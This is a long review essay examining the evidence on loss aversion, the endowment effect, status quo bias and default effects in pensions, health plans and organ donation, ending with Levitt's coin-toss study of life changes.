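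Dana Zeif and Eldad Yechiam found other problems with the usual lists. A common list offers a series of bets, each with an even chance of winning $100 or losing some amount, and the possible loss rises from $10 to $100 down the list. Researchers divide the gain by the smallest loss the person refuses, so someone who refuses the $10 loss scores 10, and someone who first refuses at $50 scores 2. A person who picked a stopping point at random would score more than 3 on average and look strongly loss-averse. The rising order may also make the list look like an exam question whose right answer is the first and safest bet.

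*Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) removed these features one at a time. Online participants first saw a list of bets, each with a gain of 6 and a loss between 2 and 7. Showing the bets in random rather than rising order cut the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32. Across both orders, only 23 percent accepted the bet with 6 to win and 6 to lose. In the next study, the losses ran from 4 to 8, centered on the gain, and 51 percent accepted the same bet.

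The average λ in the second study was 0.92. This is about what the scoring method gives people who weigh gains and losses equally, so it is not clear evidence of a slight preference for gains. Someone who weighs them equally might accept a loss of 6 and refuse a loss of 7, and would then score 6/7, or 0.86.

Across the whole series, which had about 2,000 participants, loss aversion was absent for small amounts, weak when losses averaged $40 (λ = 1.16) and clear at $100 (λ = 1.54). But the participants weren't risking their own money, and an imaginary loss of $6 may not feel like a loss. Still, the unbalanced list made the same bet much less popular, even though the money there was also imaginary.

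In an earlier review, from 2013, Yechiam and Guy Hochman examined 24 studies that offered equal chances of winning and losing the same amount. According to Lejarraga and Hertwig, only four of the studies found that people avoided such bets. Lejarraga and Hertwig add that people often pay more attention to possible losses than to possible gains even when their choices show no loss aversion. This may be why so many people find the idea of loss aversion convincing.

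### Loss or inertia?

David Gal, a marketing researcher, began to doubt loss aversion in 2003, when he ran a version of the mug experiment as a graduate student. He got the usual result, but he told Undark for *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* that the participants "just didn't really care very much" about the mugs. He suspected that they kept the mugs out of inertia.

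He later asked people to imagine owning a quarter minted in one city and being offered a quarter minted in another. They preferred to keep the one they had, although they had nothing to lose by swapping. In other experiments, an extra nickel was enough to get people to trade identical goods. A mug and a bar of chocolate are harder to compare than two quarters, so a nickel might not be enough to get people to trade one for the other, and people who have no clear preference stay with what they have.

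Gal and Derek Rucker build on this in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2017), arguing that the evidence does not show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains. Gal put the point more strongly in an article for Scientific American, calling loss aversion "essentially a fallacy". He and Rucker accept that losses sometimes have more impact, but reject treating this as the rule and all other results as exceptions.

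*The case against loss aversion* (Collins 2019) describes Gal and Rucker's experiments. In one, they gave people a pen or a chocolate bar. When asked whether they wanted to swap, most people kept what they had, as usual. When people instead had to choose between keeping the item and swapping it, so that neither happened automatically, the starting item made hardly any difference. Gal and Rucker make a similar point about bets. Refusing a bet normally means doing nothing, and when people must actively choose between $0 and an even chance of winning or losing $10, they show little loss aversion.

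Collins finds the argument about the endowment effect strong, but some of the evidence for inertia weak. The coins were imaginary, and even a trivial swap takes some effort. A defender of loss aversion could also say that the new question changed the reference point, so people no longer thought of the pen as theirs. Collins rightly finds this kind of reply unsatisfying, because one can adjust the reference point after the fact to fit almost any result.

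Inertia also doesn't easily explain why people become much less willing to take an even bet as the stakes rise. The average gain is zero whether the amount is $6 or $100, so the motive to act is the same. Risk aversion could explain the change in somebody with very little money, but Collins notes that standard theory can explain it at a few hundred dollars only with great difficulty. People therefore seem to have some real dislike of losing money when the stakes are large enough to matter.

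A person who refuses a trade out of inertia may not be protecting anything. Gal's participants probably would not have minded if somebody had quietly exchanged their quarter for another, whereas a loss-averse owner would have minded, at least at first.

### Knowledge, age and the reply to the sceptics

The fullest defence of loss aversion is *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), which draws on five samples totalling 17,720 people. Critics had complained that researchers relied on students, for whom even modest sums are large. Mrkva and his colleagues included more than 3,000 millionaires and kept some bets small, with losses of at most €7 in one study. They still found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience.

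However, people who knew more about a subject were less loss-averse. One sample was 360 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland who had recently bought a family car. Interviewers asked how much they would pay for improvements in safety, comfort, fuel economy and navigation, and how much they would accept to give them up. Those who knew a lot about fuel economy had a smaller gap between the two prices for fuel economy, but not for comfort.

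Mrkva and his colleagues explain this by saying that people often work out what something is worth only when asked. An owner thinks first of its good points, while a buyer thinks first of what else the money could do, and whatever comes to mind first counts for more. A person who already knows the value of good fuel economy has less to work out and is less affected by the order of these thoughts. The researchers also found that older people were more loss-averse, and suggest that first thoughts influence them more.

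Zeif and Yechiam designed their experiments in response to this study. They point out that its bets came from the kind of unbalanced list that produces high scores, and that in most of the samples the average λ was even higher than 2.25. They reproduced the result with the original list but not with a balanced one. They found no link with age. The finding about car buyers is less vulnerable to this criticism, because it comes from prices rather than bets and concerns differences between features of the same car.

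That finding has more than one possible explanation. Ignorance may lead people to misjudge what they own, a mistake that knowledge corrects. But people who know little about comfort in cars also have a reason to be careful about selling it, since they could easily accept too little. Attachment would weaken with knowledge in either case, so we can't tell from the weakening alone which explanation is right.

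### Are loss-averse people also attached to their things?

If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, people who avoid bets should also ask high prices for what they own. Surveys by Chapman and colleagues showed little sign of this. The researchers used lottery tickets because tickets, like bets, pay in money. If they had used mugs, a critic could have attributed the result to people feeling differently about losing mugs and losing cash.

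They measured λ in three ways, corrected for measurement error, allowed for risk aversion, and looked separately at people who took their time over the survey. None of this changed the result. The only hint of the expected relationship was among people who scored in the top 5 to 10 percent on a reasoning test.

Dean and Ortoleva (2019) did find a link among students at a selective university. Chapman and his colleagues, including Dean and Ortoleva, partly reproduced it with students in Pittsburgh. They think the results differ mostly because the participants differed. But Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2022) found a clear correlation outside universities, in Germany, using a physical object. Fehr and Kübler (2022) found none in a representative German sample, using swaps and imaginary bets.

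The differences between these findings aren't fully explained by whether the participants were students or whether the goods were objects or tickets. Zeif and Yechiam offer one possible explanation for the positive results. If the questions about bets and the questions about prices are both lists with similar wording, people who try to get the best bargain from a list will give cautious answers to both, so the answers will correlate even if fear of loss doesn't cause them. Using their own balanced bets, Zeif and Yechiam found only a weak correlation, and they found an endowment effect in people who showed no loss aversion.

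Chapman and his colleagues found that selling and buying prices were each related to other choices. People who asked a high price for a lottery ticket also tended to name a high sum when asked what guaranteed amount was as good as a given lottery. The price they would pay for a ticket was correlated with their answers to the reverse question, which gives a guaranteed amount and asks for a lottery as good as it. Some of these correlations reached 0.66, but the two groups of answers were only weakly related to each other. People seem to treat whatever the question holds fixed as something they already have.

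### Caution

One theory that fits this pattern explains the endowment effect without loss aversion. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva proposed in 2021 that people are often unsure how to trade one thing for another, so they are cautious. Suppose you think a painting you own is worth somewhere between $300 and $500 to you. You won't sell it for less than $500, in case it is worth that much. If you didn't own it, you wouldn't pay more than $300, in case it is worth only that. Gal has suggested something similar about "fuzzy" preferences.

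People who are unsure how to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss may also avoid bets that contain both, out of caution. But someone can be unsure about paintings and sure about bets, or the reverse, so a person who is reluctant in one case need not be reluctant in the other.

The theory could also help explain why selling and buying prices are so weakly related. People who like a thing more should ask and offer more for it, while people who are less sure of its value should ask more but offer less. If these differences are about equally large, their effects will roughly cancel. The theory also fits the findings that people trade tokens of known cash value freely and that the gap between selling and buying prices is smaller among knowledgeable car buyers. Other explanations remain possible. For example, people may pay too much attention to the good features of things they received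 for free.

Caution makes many refusals to sell look more sensible. A person who isn't sure what her flat is worth to her can usually sell it next year, but may never get it back once it is sold. The case for caution is weaker for a mug that any shop can replace. Even then, a cautious owner who asks $6 for the mug just can't rule out that it is worth that much to her, so her asking price doesn't measure its value to her.

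### Gain-seekers and the role of expectations

Even when the average λ is above 1, some people are gain-seeking, meaning they give gains more weight than equal losses. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,524 participants, classing about three quarters as loss-averse and one quarter as gain-seeking. It also cites work by Chapman, Snowberg and others in which up to 59 percent of the general population were gain-seeking. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people of all kinds are loss-averse, though the unbalanced lists may account for some of the disagreement.

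The first experiment involved 500 people in San Diego and a dull task, copying out lines of blurry Greek text. Participants said how many lines they would do at a fixed rate, such as 20 cents each, and how many at an uncertain rate, such as a coin toss between 10 and 30 cents. The average pay is the same, but loss-averse people will do less at the uncertain rate because a low rate would disappoint them. By this measure 71 percent were loss-averse, with an average λ of 1.65. In this model people also care about the pay itself, so a λ of 1.65 means that a loss counts only about 1.3 times as much as a gain overall. The estimates for individuals were imprecise, and only 39 percent of participants were loss-averse by a statistically clear margin. Another 11 percent were clearly gain-seeking, and the rest could have been either.

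The same experiment tested where people's reference points come from. Participants had an even chance of being paid 20 cents for each line they copied. Otherwise they would get a fixed sum regardless of how much they copied, which was likely to be $20 in one version and likely to be nothing in the other. If people judge their pay against what they had before, the fixed sum should not affect how hard they work. If they judge it against what they expected, those who expected $20 will feel a loss when they earn only a few dollars from copying, and can reduce that loss by copying more. On average, participants chose to copy about 26 percent more when $20 was likely, and the increase was larger among those with a higher λ.

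The second experiment, with 1,024 people in Bonn, used objects such as a thermos and a picnic mat. Campos-Mercade and his colleagues first estimated λ from how much each person favoured an object they had just received over another. They then gave everyone a new object and offered to swap it. In some sessions people could keep the object if they wished, while in others they had a 50% chance of having to swap whatever they chose, so anyone who tried to keep it knew they might still lose it.

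In the model, a person with an object worth X to them and an alternative worth Y should try to keep the first, in the uncertain sessions, only if

X ≥ Y × (1 + ½(λ − 1)) / (1 − ½(λ − 1)).

With λ = 1.5, a person should keep the object only if it is worth at least 1.67 times as much to them as the alternative. Agreeing to swap removes the uncertainty, and a loss-averse person should be willing to give up some value for that. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 0.6, so a gain-seeking person should keep the object even if they like the alternative somewhat better.

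About 38 percent of people swapped in both kinds of session, so the threat of a forced swap had no effect on average. But it made people with a high λ more willing to swap and people with a low λ less willing. Earlier experiments of this kind had produced contradictory results, perhaps because they mixed the two groups.

The model did not fit the results perfectly. In the first experiment, it predicted that gain-seekers would work less when $20 was likely, but they worked slightly more. In the second, the reaction changed direction at a λ of about 1.5 instead of the predicted 1. Campos-Mercade and his colleagues conclude that expectations matter, but so do other things, possibly including the status quo itself.

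People's attachment to the familiar may therefore be partly attachment to what they were counting on. The two are usually the same, since most people expect to have tomorrow what they have today. They differ for a tenant who has known for a year that the building will be demolished. They also differ for an employee who has been promised a promotion and is then told to stay in the old job, so keeping the status quo is a loss for that employee.

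### Taste or artefact

A preference deserves more respect if the person holds it steadily than if it depends on how the question was asked. The list of bets that people are shown influences their measured λ, even though seeing a £40 prize doesn't change how much anyone needs £10. This suggests that λ is an artefact of the experiment rather than a stable trait that differs between people, which would look like a taste.

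There is some evidence that loss aversion is a personal trait. Campos-Mercade and his colleagues estimated people's loss aversion (λ) from one pair of objects, and the estimates predicted what those people did with a different pair. The researchers also cite findings that attitudes to gains and losses are stable over time and correlate with gambling and investing in shares.

Loss aversion does not seem to carry over well from one part of life to another, so someone who hates losing money at cards may not mind changing jobs. In San Diego, λ for copying text correlated at only 0.09 with λ for bets, and λ for bets did not predict how people reacted to the prospect of $20.

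Measurements of individuals are also unreliable. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart randomly split each participant's choices in an existing dataset into halves and estimated λ from each half. A person who ranked in the middle on one half could rank among the most or least loss-averse on the other. Abburu and his colleagues found that two closely related statistical methods ranked people almost identically, but other pairs of methods agreed much less, with correlations as low as 0.4. The choice of method also changed who counted as loss-averse. These results do not prove that there is nothing to measure, but they do mean that a λ estimated from a few bets is weak evidence of how loss-averse a person is.

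Stability isn't a perfect guide to value either, because people can make the same mistake all their lives and a sensible preference can change with circumstances. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe a theory from the study of animal behaviour in which what matters is having enough to survive. An animal with slightly more food than it needs should avoid risk, because a loss could be fatal and a gain is merely pleasant. A starving animal should gamble, because the same gain could save it. Both would be right, although an observer who measured λ would get opposite results for the two. A change in a preference would count against it if the person could not connect the change with anything they care about, and the effect of the other bets on the list seems to be a change of this kind.

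Most of these measurements concern sums that people could lose without any change in their lives. A λ measured on small bets, whether high or near 1, is therefore weak evidence about whether someone has good reason to refuse to leave a home or a job.

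## Defaults and inertia in real choices

People who keep the wrong mug lose very little, but people who stay in the wrong health plan or pension fund can lose a lot of money over the years. The larger stakes give them more reason to look at the alternatives. If they still stay with what they have, either they are strongly drawn to the status quo or they never get round to looking.

### The same options with a different label

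Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire asked about jobs, safety budgets, car colours and other choices, as well as an inheritance. They gave it to 486 students, most of them first-year business students, who had 20 to 25 minutes to complete it. Each student saw only one version of each question, either a plain list of options or a list with one option already in place.

In one question, students chose between an academic job on the East Coast and one on the West Coast. When neither was described as their current job, 26 percent chose the West Coast. When students were told to imagine that they already worked there, 79 percent chose to stay. The effect was unusually large in this case, but describing an option as the status quo usually made students more likely to choose it.

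Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the pattern in two equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option from a plain list, then

share when the option is in place = 0.17 + 0.83N

share when another option is in place = 0.83N.

An option that attracts 10 percent of people from a plain list should attract about 25 percent when it is presented as the current option, while one that attracts 80 percent should rise only to about 83 percent. This pattern would appear if one person in six chose the current option whatever it was and everyone else ignored the label, though a weaker pull on many people could produce similar averages.

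The students were also asked what rent difference would make them move between two office buildings, with the new landlord paying all the moving costs. Those who started in the newer building wanted an average of 22 percent off the rent to move to the older one, while those who started in the older building would pay only about 10 percent more, measured on the same base, to move to the newer one.

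The evidence is weaker when the status quo is the student's own earlier choice. In one problem, students leased aircraft for an airline for two years and could change the fleet at no cost. When the first-year forecast was good, 87 percent leased a large fleet. Of the students who first saw a bad forecast, and so often started with a small fleet, only 66 percent chose a large one when the forecast improved. But two of the four versions of this problem produced no clear effect.

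Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans online. They found the bias again for safety budgets, investments and jobs, but hardly at all for car colours. They point out that a buyer can change the colour of a car on order just by telling the dealer, and she knows exactly what she will get. People asked about jobs, however, may factor in the cost of moving house.

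The lack of an effect for car colours matters because that question gave people the fewest sensible reasons to keep the current option. The questionnaires are therefore good evidence that labelling an option "current" attracts people, but much weaker evidence that the label attracts them when they can't infer anything from it.

In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021) used real money rather than hypothetical questions to test whether students at the University of St Andrews favoured a lottery they already owned. Each student made a single choice between lotteries, then drew a numbered ball to determine the prize. One lottery paid £2, £4 or £6. Another had the same average prize but more risk and a higher top prize. When students owned neither, 34 percent chose the riskier one. Other students received an envelope containing a card for the riskier lottery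 two minutes before they chose. An experimenter would come to their desk to exchange it if they wished, but 61 percent kept it.

That comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the students with the envelopes also had a third, clearly inferior lottery on their list. When students had the same three lotteries but no envelope, 45 percent chose the riskier one. The fair comparison is between 45 and 61 percent, and the difference could just about be due to chance.

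Only one of the students with an envelope mentioned convenience. Most of those who gave a clear answer said they had chosen the largest possible prize, which was the main advantage of the lottery they held. Students without an envelope were more likely to mention the good odds of winning the top prize in the safer lottery. The students may have made up these reasons afterwards, but their answers suggest that many with an envelope considered switching, and that owning a lottery drew their attention to its strengths.

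### Health plans and pension funds

In 1986, about 9,185 Harvard employees belonged to one of eight health plans. The dominant plan, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, had enrolled 62 percent of employees in 1980 but was losing share to newer plans. Only about 3 percent of employees changed plans in a typical year. To find out whether the others were content with their plans or stayed out of inertia, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared them with new employees of the same age, who had no existing plan to keep. The table shows the share in the standard Blue Cross plan.

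| Age | Joined a plan in 1985 or 1986 | Joined before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Blue Cross was two to four times as popular among longer-serving employees as among new employees of the same age. Employees would have had to switch plans about ten times as often as they did for the two groups to end up with similar plans.

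However, long-standing members may have had something to lose that newcomers did not. Blue Cross let patients choose their own doctors, and someone who had seen the same doctor for ten years had good reason to value this. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version in 1985 with the same freedom of choice, 466 members of the standard plan moved to it within a year, far more than moved to any competitor. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that they did so because the cheaper version was familiar and easy to compare with the old one. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that people were willing to change insurance as long as they could keep their doctor.

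The inertia in American teachers' pensions is harder to justify. Members of one large scheme divided their contributions between two funds, one holding mainly bonds and loans and the other holding company shares. They could change the split for future contributions every year at no cost, and nearly all of those surveyed knew this. Yet after an average of 12 years in the scheme, only 28 percent had ever done so.

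Only a third of the members thought their original split was an informed choice, while a quarter called it a guess. Nearly half had put 50 percent in each fund. Most of those who had changed the split could say why, but very few of the others had a reason for leaving it alone.

Leaving an allocation unchanged for 12 years isn't clear evidence of bias, because new members divided their money in much the same way as existing members of the same age. But an observer can infer little about people's preferences from this persistence, because the original allocation may have been a guess that they never reconsidered.

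### Automatic enrolment

In an ordinary 401(k), the usual American workplace savings plan, employees save nothing until they sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer pays a fixed share of their wages into the plan, usually 3 to 6 percent, unless they opt out. Employees have the same options in both cases, so the default causes any differences in what they do.

Automatic enrolment greatly increases participation in retirement savings plans. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) review 25 years of research, much of it their own, in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. In 2001 Madrian and Shea found that automatic enrolment raised participation at a large company from 37 to 86 percent among employees with three to 15 months' service. Choi and others then found increases of 50 to 67 percentage points at other companies after six months,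 but only 31 to 34 points after three years. By comparison, when one company with automatic enrolment stopped adding its own money to what employees saved, participation fell by only 8 points.

The default also affected how much people saved. One company enrolled new employees at 3 percent of pay and later raised the default to 6 percent, the lowest rate that earned the full employer contribution. One to two years after joining, 28 percent of employees hired under the 3 percent default were saving 3 percent of their pay, compared with 4 percent of those hired under the 6 percent default.

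A survey at another company suggests that people want to save but don't get round to it. About 68 percent of employees thought they were saving too little, and 24 percent planned to save more in the near future, but only 3 percent did so. By their own account, many of these employees stayed at a savings rate they did not like.

### Where the savings went

The early studies mostly followed people who stayed with one employer for a year or two. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tried to estimate what automatic policies add to retirement savings over a whole career. They studied nine companies that introduced such policies for new employees only between 2005 and 2011, comparing about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before.

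At the four companies that introduced automatic enrolment on its own, the estimated gain shrank as the researchers took more into account:

| What the estimate includes | Gain in saving, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year | 2.2% |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8% |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.5% |
| Money withdrawn on leaving | 0.6% |

The estimate first falls because people who have to sign up for themselves gradually do so, and many catch up with those their employer enrolled. It falls again because many employers take back some or all of their own contributions if an employee leaves within a few years, and between 43 and 90 percent of new employees at these companies left within five years.

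The largest reduction comes from withdrawals. When people left a company, they cashed out 42 percent of the money in their retirement accounts. People with small balances were especially likely to do this, and automatic enrolment creates many small balances.

Some employers also raise the contribution rate by 1 percent of pay each year unless the employee objects. An earlier study reported that 85 percent of people accept these increases when they are the default, but it mostly counted people who had not yet opted out before the first increase. In a sample of 21 companies, Choi and colleagues found that the rate rose for only 43 percent of people on the first increase date and 29 percent on the third. They estimate the long-run gain at 0.2 percent of pay, down from 0.3 percent in the first version of their paper. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College reports in *Savings Boost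 from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* that a simple projection from the first year would have given 1.8 percent.

These estimates assume that people behave in every later job as they did in the one the researchers observed, and that every later employer has the same kind of plan. Nine companies are also a small sample. But *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found much the same in more than 100 American plans and a representative British sample. Automatic enrolment increased saving greatly at 12 months but only modestly at 36, though it made savings considerably less unequal.

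Extra debt may offset some of the remaining gain. When Britain made automatic enrolment compulsory, the government assigned small employers their starting dates at random, which gave researchers a natural experiment. Beshears and his co-authors found that each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debts, but enrolled employees also defaulted on fewer loans and were more likely to get a mortgage. An earlier study of civilian employees of the US Army found no clear increase in most kinds of debt, but it was too small to rule out an increase as large as Britain's.

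The long-run results make it hard to read either group's inaction as a preference. Many employees who did not sign up in their first months joined later, so they had not been rejecting the plan. Staying enrolled did not always reflect a decision to save for old age either, since many who did so took the money as soon as they could. Beshears and colleagues point out that taking it need not have been a mistake, because somebody between jobs may badly need the cash.

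### Organ donation

One of the best-known examples of a default effect comes from a 2003 study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which compared European countries where people must sign up to become organ donors after death with countries that presume consent unless people object. On average, Johnson and Goldstein found that about 15 percent of people had consented in the four opt-in countries and 98 percent in the seven opt-out countries, as Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) note in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*.

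The two figures count consent differently. The opt-in figure counts only people who signed up as donors, while the opt-out figure includes everybody who did nothing, many of whom may never have thought about the subject. We learn something about the wishes of the 15 percent who signed up and the 2 percent who objected, but very little about anyone else.

Registered consent also doesn't lead directly to transplants. Hospitals need trained staff and a system for finding donors in time, and in many opt-out countries doctors still ask the family. Dallacker and her colleagues examined deceased donation in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each country switched to an opt-out system. The odds of donation were rising by about 2.7 percent a year anyway, and the switch did not add to this. The best estimate of its effect was a 1.7 percent fall in the odds, with a plausible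 range from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise.

In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) also looked at living donors, who mostly give a kidney. They compared six places that switched to an opt-out system between 2000 and 2023, including England, Wales and the Netherlands, with 18 countries that kept an opt-in system. Deceased donors rose by 7 percent, or 1.2 per million people, but this increase could be due to chance. Living donors fell by 29 percent, or 4.6 per million.

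When organ donation becomes opt-out, people may conclude that there are now enough organs. In surveys and experiments, people under an opt-out system were more likely to believe this and less willing to donate a kidney to a friend or stranger. The effect was weaker for donations to close relatives, as one would expect if people give to family regardless of the national supply.

The size of the fall in living donors is uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 0.6 to 8.6 per million. Three of the six switches also took place in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic disrupted transplants, and it may not have affected the comparison countries to the same degree. The total number of donors did not change significantly, but even a stable total would be hard to evaluate, because a deceased donor can provide two kidneys while a kidney from a living donor tends to work better.

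Once an employer has enrolled somebody in a pension, it can deduct the contributions without any further decision. With organ donation, by contrast, a hospital usually needs other people to act, and a grieving family may not regard a relative's silence as a wish to donate.

### How large are default effects?

In 2019 Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, with nearly 74,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of this size would raise the share of people who choose an option from 50 percent to roughly 75 percent. But the results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

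A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the options and prices alone. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results on nudges of many kinds and found an average effect of 0.43. However, researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. After correcting the same data for this, Maier and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.04, and Szászi and colleagues estimated it at 0.01.

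Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an even larger analysis, which combined 14 earlier meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. The average effect was small and positive, but it was indistinguishable from zero after correction for selective publication. The researchers found no reliable way to tell which nudges work. They rated most of the 14 meta-analyses as poor quality, so the result partly reflects the quality of the literature.

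Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 blog post, objects that an average near zero doesn't mean that nudges do nothing. The corrected models still imply that effects differ greatly from one nudge to another. They also assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 percent of the observed effects are positive, a curve centred on zero can fit them only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. We can't tell from the data whether this happened or whether most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones.

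This is a good objection to the headline "no evidence for nudging". The post also reports that the positive effects alone average 0.26 in one corrected model and 0.44 in the other. This is a weaker argument, because any spread of effects around zero has a positive half, whose average is positive by definition. The post gives better evidence when it estimates that about 72 percent of the statistically significant positive results would succeed again in an exact repetition.

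An average over all nudges is a poor guide to the effect of defaults, because it mixes pension enrolment with things like cafeteria portion sizes. Selective publication may well have inflated the 0.68 figure too, but it can hardly explain a jump from 37 to 86 percent in a company's own records, which other employers' records confirm. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) also found a large effect when they assigned the default at random. Employees in Afghanistan were 40 percentage points more likely to take part in a savings scheme if they were enrolled by default, about the same increase as a 50 percent bonus on their savings produced.

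Defaults can have a very large effect on which option people are recorded as having, but they have a much smaller effect, and sometimes none, on how much people eventually save or how many patients receive a kidney.

### Why people stay

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, consider four possible causes of default effects: the time and effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and anchoring on the default contribution rate. They show that the best default for employees depends on which of these causes the effect. People may also take a default as advice or fear losing what they have. An employer can't tell from its records which of these reasons led an employee to keep the default.

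If people keep a default because switching takes effort, their choice shows only that the alternative isn't worth the trouble. Choukhmane estimates that employees behave as if changing their pension contributions cost them about $250. Earlier studies had put the cost at thousands of dollars, which would suggest either enormous reluctance to switch or a strong liking for the default. Choukhmane's estimate is lower because it accounts for people's ability to save more later, which reduces what they lose by waiting.

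Staying with an option because switching takes effort can be rational, but it isn't a sign that the person values the option. People who stay for this reason will leave if switching becomes easier. Two large employers gave employees who had not yet enrolled in the retirement savings plan a simplified form, on which they could tick a box to join at a preset contribution rate. The form raised participation in this group by 10 to 20 percentage points.

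Procrastination is harder to defend. Many people give extra weight to whatever happens today, which economists call present bias. Filling in a form is a nuisance today and the benefit comes much later, so they put it off until tomorrow, when the same reasoning applies. Blumenstock and his co-authors attribute the effect in Afghanistan largely to present bias and to the mental effort of working out different savings plans. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?*, which links American retirement accounts to survey answers, also finds that present bias is an important influence under automatic enrolment, while financial knowledge matters more where employees have to sign up.

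One company required new employees to state by a deadline how much they wanted to save, even if the answer was nothing. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher than when people could ignore the question. The ordinary system took two and a half years to reach the same level. This suggests that most of the people who put off joining had no objection to saving. But delay can be reasonable. A new employee who may soon leave, and would then forfeit the employer's contributions, has less to gain by joining at once.

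People who haven't noticed that they have a choice reveal nothing about their values by staying. Many people counted as organ donors in opt-out countries probably haven't noticed. The same may be true of some people who make costly pension choices. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes an employer that added money only to contributions above 12 percent of pay, so the default was probably a poor choice for most people. Employees who stayed at exactly 12 percent earned about a third less than one would expect from the savings rates of their colleagues. Poorer employees seem more likely to have found the decision harder, or to have had less time for it, than to have had an especially strong preference for saving 12 percent of their pay and forgoing the employer's money.

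Other people stay with the default because they assume that whoever set it knew what they were doing. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had more influence when people could see them as a recommendation. Following advice is often sensible, and the pensions department may know more than a new employee does. But if she accepts the default for that reason, her choice adds no independent support for it. The number of employees who accept a 3 percent default rate therefore partly reflects their employer's own opinion.

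Of the listed causes, only fear of loss involves caring about the current option itself. In the same meta-analysis, defaults had stronger effects when people saw them as something they already had, which fits both loss aversion and the behaviour of the students with lottery cards. People may also stay to avoid regret. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that people blame themselves more when a bad result follows from a change than when it follows from leaving things alone. Whether such feelings are a good reason to stay depends partly on whether the loss would hurt as much as people expect.

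Most of the evidence on pensions suggests that people keep the default because switching takes effort and they put it off, rather than because they fear a loss. Gal and Rucker suspected something similar in the mug experiments. Few people are likely to feel attached to a contribution rate they didn't choose. Staying with an option is better evidence that people value it when they have looked at the alternatives, could switch easily and aren't treating the default as advice. The students in St Andrews nearly met these conditions, but they had owned the card they kept for only two minutes. A Harvard employee who kept Blue Cross to stay with her doctor had more to lose by switching, yet in the enrolment records she would look the same as a colleague who had never opened the brochure.

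## How people fare after a change, and what they choose on reflection

Researchers can't learn from enrolment records whether the Harvard employee who kept Blue Cross would have been happier with another plan, or whether she would have kept it after carefully considering the alternatives. They have to follow people after a change or ask them to reconsider their choices. Following people is difficult because those who leave a job or a marriage differ in many ways from those who stay, and researchers can't randomly assign people to divorce.

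### Letting a coin decide

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a way around this problem. For about a year from January 2013, the economist Steven Levitt ran a website for people who were struggling with a decision. Visitors picked a question, such as whether to quit their job, said how happy they were and how likely they were to make the change, and then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed the visitors two months and six months later. About 30 percent also named a friend or relative, and he surveyed those people too. There were 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship.

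A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. Outside raters had judged ten of the questions important, including those about jobs, relationships, children and moving house. On these questions, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely than people who got tails to have made the change within six months. On less important questions, such as those about diets and hair dye, the difference was 30 points.

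People were also slow to change. On average, they had put their chance of changing at 42 percent. After two months, half of those who got heads and a quarter of those who got tails had changed, which was fewer overall than they had predicted. By six months the shortfall had disappeared, so at least some of the early reluctance was delay, as with the employees who eventually joined their pension plans.

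Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change were about 1 point happier, on a ten-point scale, than people who had not. This could just mean that people with better prospects are more willing to change. But chance decided who got heads, so Levitt could estimate what the change itself did:

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

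For important decisions, his estimates imply differences of about 0.24 points in happiness and 0.112 in behaviour. If the coin affected happiness only through the decision, the people it swayed account for the whole 0.24 points, so changing made them happier by 0.24/0.112, or about 2.15 points.

| Decision | Increase in changes after heads | Effect of changing on happiness at six months | Approximate 95 percent range |
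|---|---|---|---|
| All important questions | 11 points | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quit a job | 7 points | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| End a relationship | 16 points | +2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Go back to school | 13 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Have a child | 19 points | −0.5 | −3.0 to 2.1 |
| All less important questions | 30 points | −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

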